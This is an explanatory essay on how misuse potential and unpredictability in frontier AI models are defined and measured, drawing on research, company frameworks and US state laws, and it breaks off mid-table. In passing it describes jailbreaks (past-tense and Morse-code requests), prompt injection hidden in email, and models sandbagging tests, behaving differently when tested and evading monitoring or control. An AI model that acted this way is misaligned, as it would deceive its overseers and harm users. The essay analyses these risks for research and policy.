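# Misuse potential and unpredictability in frontier AI systems: how each is defined, forecast and measured, and whether they can be separated

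## What misuse potential and unpredictability mean

Researchers, governments and AI companies often attribute misuse potential and unpredictability to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A model's misuse potential is how much harm a person could deliberately do with it. Unpredictability can mean that a model has skills its developers did not expect, that it acts in ways they did not intend, or that it responds differently when given the same task twice. The two properties often appear together, but they call for different tests and remedies, and dealing with one may not affect the other.

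A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, from translation to programming. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) loosely define a frontier model as one that comes close to or exceeds the average capability of the best existing models, and that also differs from other models in its scale, its design or its mix of capabilities and behaviours. The first condition concerns them because a more capable model creates more opportunities to cause harm, and the second because researchers understand a novel model less well. Concerns similar to misuse potential and unpredictability were therefore both among the reasons for singling out frontier models.

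### How a model produces an answer

A model learns its skills in training; developers do not write them by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of a 2023 government summit, describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed a network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, whenever the output is wrong. A language model's one task at this stage is to predict the next token, a chunk of text that may be a word or part of one. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model. They may train it on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify.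 They also teach it to decline harmful requests.

Neither stage gives developers full control over the outcome. Bengio and colleagues point out that the training objective captures only part of what developers want, because predicting the next word overlaps with being accurate and helpful but is not the same. Developers learn much about the system they have made by testing it.

The finished model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens for a typical model. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i and T is the temperature,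 the probability of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, with probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become about 84% and 16%, and at T = 2 they become about 60% and 40%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 100%. Since each token depends on the ones before it, one different token near the start can change the rest of the answer.

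A model often gives different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that should make its output repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause to changes in how many requests a server processes together. That number affects the order in which the server does additions, and because computers round numbers, the order can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Other people's requests can therefore change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Engineers can remove this effect by fixing the order of the additions, but the model then runs somewhat more slowly.

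Many models now work as agents, which means they use tools to take actions, such as browsing the web, running code or creating files, and pursue a goal over many steps with little human oversight. The software that connects a model to its tools is called scaffolding. Misuse potential and unpredictability both matter more in agents because their outputs have direct effects and each step builds on the one before, including any odd choices.

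### Misuse potential

A model that finds security flaws in a program's code can help a defender repair them or an intruder exploit them. Knowledge or technology that serves both beneficial and harmful ends in this way is called dual-use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes cybersecurity in *Expanding Project Glasswing* as one of many fields where AI skills "can empower attackers and defenders alike".

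How much the intruder gains depends partly on the model's capability, meaning how good it is at finding flaws when someone tries hard to get it to do so. It also depends on the strength of the safeguards, the measures that keep a model from giving harmful help. The safeguard users meet most often is refusal, in which the model declines a request because its developers trained it to. Other safeguards sit outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous questions or answers, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring of how people use the model. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past safeguards, and it can be simple. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training.

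The remaining part is access, meaning who can use the model and on what terms. A company may keep a model for its own staff, sell it to vetted customers, offer it to everyone or publish the weights for download. An open-weight model gives users the most access, since they can remove its safeguards, run it where nobody monitors them and keep it permanently.

OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that the risk from cyber skills depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. A month later, it gave an example in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration attack for a published software flaw and offered a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the demonstration but would not run it against a live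 website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a small group of specialists, accepted the same request, built a tool for attacking live targets and tested it by breaking into a local test service. OpenAI said that it had trained this variant mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be significantly more capable.

If that is right, most of the difference in what these users could do came from safeguards and access, while capability stayed almost the same. The evidence is a few examples the company chose and its statement of what it intended. Capability and safeguards can also change together. An earlier variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, refused less and also gained skills, including analyzing compiled programs without their source code.

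The parts also limit one another. If a model that is very good at finding flaws never leaves the laboratory, it is of no use to outsiders unless they steal it. Making a model freely available is of little use to people looking for flaws if the model can't find them.

### Three kinds of unpredictability

An unforeseen capability is something a model can do that its developers did not predict. Some such capabilities appear during training. Scaling laws, which relate a model's overall performance to its size, data and computing power, do not predict which particular skills will appear or when. Others go unnoticed in a finished model. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had been in use for many months before researchers showed that, without any change to the model, it did much better on some problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps.

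Unforeseen behaviour is anything a model does that its developers neither intended nor anticipated. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from an international conference, mentions chatbots that were trained to say things users approve of and learned to pander to each user's opinions. The surprise was when the chatbots agreed with people, not that they could.

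Run-to-run variation is the difference in what a model does across attempts at the same task. Some variation is normal because models sample their outputs.

A model can behave consistently and still surprise people. Song and colleagues describe a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. Repeating the request would have shown little variation, but the developers had not thought to try Morse code.

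Conversely, a model's individual answers can be unpredictable even when the overall pattern is predictable. If a model answers "heads" with a probability of 70% and "tails" with a probability of 30%, nobody can be sure what its next answer will be. Over 1,000 independent runs, though, "heads" will come up about 700 times, and in 95% of such batches the count will fall between roughly 672 and 728.

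Whether a capability or behaviour is unforeseen also depends on what people knew beforehand, and it is no longer unforeseen once they understand it. Until recently, as Barolo recounts, language models would confidently give the wrong number of r's in "strawberry". This baffled many users, but it happened because models process the word as a few tokens and not as a string of letters. Someone who knows that can expect trouble with other spelling questions too. Run-to-run variation, by contrast, depends on the model, its settings and the machines that run it, and learning more about it does not reduce it.

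### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Safety testing also depends on the distinction between capability, which is what a model can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do in given circumstances. Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing frontier models for both. Dangerous capability evaluations would establish whether a model could, for example, break into computer systems, help someone acquire weapons or manipulate people. Alignment evaluations would establish whether it tends to use its capabilities harmfully, for instance by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it. Such conduct is a form of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend.

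On their account, a dangerous capability can lead to harm if a person misuses it or if a misaligned model applies it without any malicious user. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse, misalignment or both. The developer then has to show that its controls are strong enough, and cannot rely only on the model's good conduct so far.

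Capability is hard to test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Testers approximate trying through elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full capability with better prompts, tools or further training. A success is more informative than a failure, because a model that fails may lack the skill or the testers may not have found the right prompt. Bengio and colleagues add that the model may be sandbagging, which means performing below its capability in a test. Researchers have observed this in experiments.

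Propensities also need a different kind of scale. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula for capability, in which the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. With a propensity, both too much and too little can hurt, so they multiply two such curves:

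P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, L and U are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. One example offers a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars, which pay 10, 15 and 5 dollars on average. A very cautious model picks the first option and a reckless one picks the last. Both earn less on average than the second option pays, because of their attitude to risk rather than poor arithmetic.

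Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other of a trait and found that capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. They used easy questions so that lack of skill would not obscure the result. Their study is therefore good evidence that testers can measure capability and propensity separately under favourable conditions, but weaker evidence about hard tasks in the real world. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) supplies scales for more traits and cites the European Union's code of practice for AI developers as one reason to consider propensities.

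A model's general ability does not seem to predict how safely it will act. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests of risky conduct by agents, compared models' safety scores with their ratings on LMArena, a widely used measure of general language ability. The correlation was about 0.10, so a linear relationship with the ratings accounts for about 1% of the variation in safety scores. However, LMArena does not measure skill at causing harm, so the result does not show how dangerous capabilities relate to the propensity for risky conduct.

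The distinction between capability and propensity only partly matches the one between misuse potential and unpredictability. Refusal is a propensity, and Shevlane and colleagues list resistance to malicious users among the things alignment evaluations should check. When a model refuses a request in English but grants it in Morse code, its behaviour is unforeseen and a safeguard has failed, so misuse potential and unpredictability overlap by definition in that case.

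### What it would take to separate them

Whether misuse potential and unpredictability can be separated depends on whether one can be known, measured or changed without the other. These are three different tests, and a pair of properties can pass one but fail another.

If misuse potential and unpredictability rose in lockstep from model to model, a developer could measure one and infer the other. Otherwise, the developer would need to assess each separately.

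A tester who estimates how much the flaw-finding model would help an intruder can count only the capabilities that elicitation has revealed. An unforeseen capability can therefore make the estimate lower than the model's actual misuse potential, which does not depend on what the tester knows. Run-to-run variation is a smaller problem for measurement, and repeated trials can reduce it.

Developers can sometimes change one property with little effect on the other. Setting the temperature to zero in a model that finds security flaws removes most of the variation between runs, but the model remains nearly as useful to an intruder, who loses only the chance to get a better answer by repeating a request. Restricting the model to vetted defenders lowers its misuse potential without making its answers more consistent. Neither step reveals what else the model can do. Other measures may reduce both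 properties. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. This lowers its misuse potential and probably also makes an unforeseen capability in that field less likely.

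## How governments, researchers and developers describe frontier AI

Most official descriptions of frontier AI mention both misuse potential and unpredictability. They usually treat misuse as one of the harms to prevent, while unpredictability more often appears as a reason why harm is hard to prevent. In one influential definition, unpredictability also helps determine which models count as frontier AI.

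The phrase "frontier AI" is older than these concerns. A search for it in Scopus, a database of academic articles, found only nine results (Making Science Public, 2023). The earliest, a 2019 article about medicine by Chinese authors, used the phrase for cutting-edge research in general. In 2023 a group of researchers gave it a narrower meaning tied to public safety.

### A definition based on what a model could do

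*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses "frontier AI" to mean very capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put the public at severe risk. Foundation models learn from a broad range of data, and people can adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities are helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing personalised disinformation, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception. Weapons and disinformation would ordinarily involve a person who intends harm, while evading control would be something the model itself does. Either a person or the model could start a cyberattack.

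They wrote "could" because many of the precautions they proposed, such as testing before release, have to begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. In 2023 they did not think any model in use had reached that level of danger. But nobody could reliably predict which model would reach it first, so they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. A model can therefore meet this definition because of what people do not know about it. If thorough testing later showed that it was harmless, it would presumably stop meeting the definition, although the model itself had not changed.

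Anderljung and colleagues' treatment of narrow systems also shows how much unpredictability matters to their definition. They cite a drug-discovery program that researchers set to look for poisonous molecules. It found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Despite the obvious misuse potential, they exclude such systems because developers intend or at least foresee the harm, and a targeted law can deal with it. A general-purpose model has so many possible tasks that nobody can test them all.

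Anderljung and colleagues then described three problems for regulators. One, the "unexpected capabilities problem", is that dangerous skills can arise without anyone predicting or noticing them. Some seem to appear suddenly as models grow, although researchers dispute how much of this comes from the way they measure skills. Others appear after release, when users train a model further on their own data, connect it to tools or find better prompts. The problem also includes unforeseen behaviour. For example, years after GPT-3's release, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

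The "deployment safety problem" is that developers can't reliably keep a released model from causing harm. Attackers can jailbreak it, or hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading the message sends them the recipient's data. Developers also struggle to specify exactly how they want a model to behave, even when nobody is attacking it. The "proliferation problem" concerns access to models. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. When Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers that February, users posted the weights on several websites within a week.

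On this account, unexpected capabilities make deployment safety harder because safeguards have to cover dangers that the developer does not know about. A developer who knows that a model can help with cyberattacks, but has overlooked its skill in chemistry, may filter requests for the first and not the second. Unexpected capabilities also make proliferation worse, because a developer may publish a model's weights before learning what the model can do, and cannot take them back.

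Anderljung and colleagues support these links with reasoning and examples but do not measure their size. The argument is strongest for safeguards aimed at particular topics, but limiting a model to vetted users does some good even if nobody knows everything the model can do.

### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The declaration defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A general-purpose model qualifies if it is as capable as the best, whether or not it might be dangerous. The definition also covers some narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm, so it might include a program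 that designs poisons, which Anderljung and colleagues would exclude.

The declaration lists misuse potential as a source of risk, alongside "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories attributed both, at least in part, to the unpredictability of AI capabilities, which "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

That explanation fits loss of control better than misuse. People can easily lose control of a system if they do not know what it can do, but a criminal who uses a chatbot to write scam messages relies on a well-known capability. Unpredictability may explain why governments and developers fail to prepare for some kinds of misuse, but not why people misuse models. The signatories gave no evidence for the connection. Their declaration is a negotiated political text, and it is better evidence of what governments agreed to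 worry about than of how the two properties are related.

Others also began to define the frontier by relative capability. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that companies used nearly the same wording in their safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but concludes that there is still no agreed definition. Some of Anderljung's co-authors had preferred a definition based on new and broad capabilities, because regulators could apply it without first judging how dangerous a model was.

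### How later documents sort the risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include loss of control and unreliable output, such as invented facts and faulty code. Systemic risks are broader effects of widespread use, for example on jobs and people's ability to make their own choices.

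Unpredictability has no category of its own in this scheme. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a difficulty in managing all the risks, because new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and tests before release do not reliably show how useful or risky a model will be in practice. They call the second problem the "evaluation gap". It affected decisions about misuse in 2025, when several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers acted on what a model could do, much as Anderljung and colleagues had recommended.

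Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. If a model behaves differently in tests, evaluators could miss dangerous capabilities and underestimate its misuse potential.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group with two leaders in China and one at Cambridge, places unpredictability closer to its definition of frontier AI. It defines frontier AI by capability, includes agents and robots as well as models, and adds that these systems may create major risks that are "difficult to fully anticipate or constrain in advance". Its risk categories are misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, effects on society and thinking, and catastrophic and existential risks. The last category combines loss of control and deception with the spread of dangerous capabilities, so it covers both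 models' own conduct and misuse. The group judges that risks in the first three categories have already caused considerable harm, and that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood.

Developers can sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. Its list of capabilities includes offensive cyber skills, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and evading human oversight. Its list of propensities includes misalignment with human intent, seeking power, inventing information and performing unreliably. Deception is in both lists, as an ability and as a tendency. Another list covers a model's circumstances, such as how its developer releases it and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

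Together, the code's lists cover the three parts of misuse potential (capability, safeguards and access) and several kinds of unwanted behaviour. They cannot name a capability that nobody has foreseen, so the code deals with surprises through procedures. Signatories have to look for risks beyond the four it specifies (weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control), and their testing should include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour.

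### What American state laws cover

*California SB 53* (2025), the first of three similar state laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations on numbers), regardless of its capability or danger. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. The law puts extra duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

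Danger comes in through the risks that these companies must manage. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
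- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Help with weapons is misuse, while evading control is the model's own conduct. Unsupervised action can be either, since a criminal could send an agent to attack a hospital's network or the agent could attack it without being told to. The legislators excluded information that people can already find elsewhere in substantially similar form, so help with weapons is judged by how much a model adds to existing resources, which is close to the idea of uplift.

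Taken literally, the word "foreseeable" limits the definition to dangers that someone could have expected, although a general risk, such as help with a biological weapon, may be foreseeable even if the particular skill behind it is not. The law relies on incident reports to catch more of the unexpected dangers. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One kind of critical incident is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The legislators wrote that prompt reports would help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged.

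New York and Illinois follow the same pattern, and both of their laws take effect on January 1, 2027. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and a $500 million revenue threshold (the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Like California's lawmakers, New York's ask developers to take care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks" (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

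Law firms describe New York's definition of catastrophic risk differently. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats it as identical to California's. In Wiley's alert, the clause on models that evade control is narrower and applies only when they do so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If Wiley is right, New York's definition covers fewer cases of a model's own conduct than California's and is partly circular.

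The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) likewise begins its definition of catastrophic risk with a "foreseeable and material risk". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the threshold is again 10²⁶ operations and that the law is the first in the United States to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

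### Why laws count computing power and revenue

A developer needs to know before training a model whether a law will apply to it. Nobody can test the model at that point, but developers plan their use of computing power carefully in advance, and more computing power tends to bring broader and stronger capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues therefore considered a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training. They estimated that this much computing power would cost close to $100 million or more at 2023 prices, which suggested that a company crossing the threshold could afford to comply.

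A fixed threshold becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing power. If the amount needed for a given capability halves every year, a model that takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations today would need 8 × 10²⁵ a year from now. It would then fall below the threshold, although it would be just as useful to an attacker. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that falls over time according to a formula. California chose an annual review by its Department of Technology, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders can check it.

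California's total also leaves out the computing power used to run a finished model. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress to models that do more computing while they work out an answer. The total is at best a rough guide to capability, and it does not reflect safeguards, access or how consistently a model behaves.

The EU's AI Act uses the computing power spent on training as a rough guide to a model's capabilities. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but its developer can argue otherwise.

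The revenue threshold, by contrast, is meant to spare small companies. A well-funded new company with little revenue could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations without counting as a large frontier developer under California law. It would still have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but not a framework for managing catastrophic risks or summaries of its risk assessments. California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risks too, and that this might call for further laws.

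### Risk categories in company frameworks

Many AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they watch for and how they will respond. Versions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued in 2025 covered similar topics but differed in how much they focused on models' own conduct.

| Company and date | Mostly misuse | Mostly the model's own conduct | Could be either |
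|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber operations* | None listed separately | AI research and development |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; nuclear and radiological weapons* | Sandbagging*; undermining safeguards*; autonomous replication* | AI self-improvement; long-range autonomy* |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Reasoning that could let a model undermine human control | AI research and development |

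An asterisk marks an area that the company was still investigating and for which it had not set a full threshold. AI research could belong on either side because a model that is good at it might help a hostile group build dangerous systems or speed up development beyond what its developers could control. Under Anthropic's framework, if a model passed the first AI research threshold, the company would have to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals.

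Even for a model's own conduct, the main thresholds concerned capability. Google DeepMind, for example, asked whether a model could reason well enough to undermine human control, not whether it would tend to do so. Capability thresholds make sense as an early warning, since a model that cannot deceive anyone poses no threat of deception, whatever its tendencies. But many of the propensities listed in the EU code have no corresponding threshold.

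Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because they concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Plans for preventing loss of control were also thin, and often only described future research.

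The scores depend on a demanding standard that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped to develop. They also reflect companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promised. The low marks for finding unknown risks still matter, because governments and researchers often cite unpredictability as a reason for concern.

### Objections to the term "frontier AI"

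Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called on readers to reject the term "frontier AI". Schneier on Security's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) objects to the metaphor. It says that people in American history used the idea of an open frontier to justify land grabs and exploitation, and warns that the same could happen with AI. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* summarises another complaint, that "frontier AI" is hype about hypothetical disasters and draws attention away from the harm that AI already does.

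The term can also confuse people. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and some readers had trouble telling "frontier AI" from "foundation models" and "artificial general intelligence".

Defenders of the term "frontier AI" mostly answer that it is useful within limits. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, acknowledges Helfrich's criticism but keeps the term, defining it by comparison with the most advanced models. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* recommends it for discussions of the leading models at a given moment, and adds that governance should not focus on those models alone. The philosopher Seth Lazar responds to the broader charge of hype in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*. Lazar defends thinking ahead about frontier systems as long as people are humble about what they know and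 keep to futures they can understand reasonably well from present evidence.

The objection that the dangers are hypothetical is now weaker for misuse than for some other risks. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated groups are actively using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and that its use in scams and blackmail is well documented. The objection is stronger when the concern is about capabilities that no model has yet shown, because the argument then depends on how well anyone can predict what a model "could" do.

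## Arguments for treating them as one problem or two

Governments and companies usually list misuse separately from a model's own misconduct, but they often judge both by the model's capability. It is reasonable to list them separately because the two kinds of harm begin differently and mostly need different remedies, and to consider capability for both because how bad either can get depends partly on what the model can do.

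### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019, people in the field commonly divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents, according to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Misuse meant using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives, such as faking a video to disrupt politics. An accident was harm from a system behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misunderstands its surroundings and crashes.

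Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division drew attention only to the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, which comes from the incentives and pressures around a technology. One of their examples is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off, so better vision software would not have saved the victim. The engineers feared an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

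Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects that "accident" makes harm sound unpredictable even when developers ignored an obvious danger, while "misuse" suggests that somebody set out to cause it. Krueger expects most of the danger to come from negligence and selfishness, which fit neither word. Some readers replied that "accident" need not excuse anyone, since people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Others, including Steven Byrnes and Rob Bensinger, defended the distinction between outcomes developers intend and outcomes they don't. Much of this disagreement is about the connotations of "accident", but Krueger's point about incentives is relevant to whether the two problems can be separated, because a company in a hurry may neglect both its safeguards and its tests of the model's conduct.

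The division also leaves out gaps in knowledge, because it sorts harms by their cause. An unforeseen capability is neither an accident nor a misuse. It may never hurt anyone, or it may lead to misuse if a criminal discovers it, or to an accident if an agent uses it at the wrong moment. Run-to-run variation is not a harm in itself either. The categories can therefore help separate misuse from harmful unforeseen behaviour, but not misuse potential from unpredictability as a whole.

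Some cases belong in two categories. If an AI assistant obeys instructions that an attacker hid in an email, the attacker intends the harm, but the assistant is also doing something neither its user nor its developer wanted.

### The case for two problems

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, separates the risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. Misuse is when a user deliberately has an AI system do harm against the developer's wishes. Misalignment is when the system itself causes harm that it knows, in a very broad sense of "know", the developer did not intend. A mistake is when the system causes harm without realising it. The paper's example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Unforeseen behaviour can be misalignment or a mistake.

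They chose these categories because the remedies differ. To prevent misuse, they would keep dangerous capabilities away from malicious people by protecting the weights from theft, vetting users, training the model to refuse and monitoring its use. To prevent misalignment, they would improve how people supervise training, then restrict and monitor the finished model as if it could not be trusted. A model can still misbehave for users who have been vetted, and a thief who has the weights can misuse them however well people supervised the training.

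Both lists include monitoring and access control, although access control means limiting who can use the model on one list and what the model can reach on the other. Shah and colleagues also warn that their risk areas are not mutually exclusive, since a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

A model could be predictable and still be open to misuse. If it always did exactly what its user asked, it would produce no unforeseen behaviour, but it would help a criminal as readily as anyone else. Its misuse potential would therefore be as high as its capability and the number of people with access allowed.

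Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that making AI obedient may even make it easier to misuse. Their subject is artificial general intelligence, hypothetical AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. A would-be dictator could not carry out a long plan with a system that kept pursuing its own aims, but techniques that make AI predictable and useful would remove that obstacle. The researchers add that the same trade-off might exist for current models, with less severe consequences.

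Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the trade-off between reducing misalignment and reducing misuse is inevitable. It depends partly on whose goals a system serves, since a system that gave weight to everyone's interests would not help one group dominate the rest. But anyone who can retrain the system can use the same techniques to give it different goals. They place more hope in social measures that plausibly lower both risks, such as independent risk assessments, clear liability and less competitive pressure. They acknowledge that their argument is speculative, but it still shows that success against misalignment need not bring success against misuse.

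### The case for one problem

Anderljung and colleagues argued that an unforeseen capability can lead to misuse that nobody has prepared for. In this argument, misuse is hard to anticipate because people do not fully know what the model can do, which does not imply that the model behaves erratically.

A closer connection is that refusing a request is itself a model behaviour, as the Morse code case showed, and so can be unpredictable. Song and colleagues treat jailbreaks as failures of robustness, the ability to keep behaving as intended when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile. A model that lacks robustness therefore also has unreliable safeguards. Variation between runs can weaken them further. If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

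But this applies only to safeguards that depend on the model's own conduct. An identity check, for example, works just as well when the model is erratic. Consistency also helps only if the model consistently refuses, which a perfectly obedient model never does.

The two kinds of harm may also depend on the same capabilities. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's risk of escaping human control by multiplying three factors: misaligned motives, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. The capability factor covers autonomy, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Companies track all of these except autonomy mainly because of misuse.

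Huang and colleagues compared the scores of 13 models with how often each model completed a harmful objective without detection in 400 simulated cases. The correlation was 0.84, but this is less impressive because they built each scenario around traits that also went into the scores. A more informative result is that models with similar capabilities behaved differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had comparatively low failure rates, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed more often. Capability may be common to both problems, but it does not determine how a model behaves.

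### A model with a shared term

Simple arithmetic can show how far the problems overlap. Suppose that people make N attempts a year to misuse a model, that its safeguards fail with probability f, and that each success causes harm H, the average amount that the model's capability allows. Suppose also that the model does K ordinary tasks a year and that each leads to harmful conduct with probability c. Then

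misuse harm = N × f × H

accident harm = K × c × H

"Accident" here covers any harm that no user asked for, including harm from misalignment.

Researchers already use similar formulas for misuse and unpredictability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates misuse by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success, the harm per success and a factor for access. The access factor is 1 for a public service, less for a restricted one and possibly more for open weights. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also multiplies the number of attackers, their chances of success and the damage per attack. For a single agent acting on its own, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how widely the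 harm spreads.

As an invented example, suppose that in one year people attempt misuse 1,000 times and the safeguards have a 2% chance of failing each time, which gives 20 successes. In the same year, the system performs 10 million ordinary tasks, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harmful conduct, which gives 10 accidents. Each incident costs $1 million.

| Change | Misuse harm ($ million a year) | Accident harm ($ million a year) | Total |
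|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 30 |
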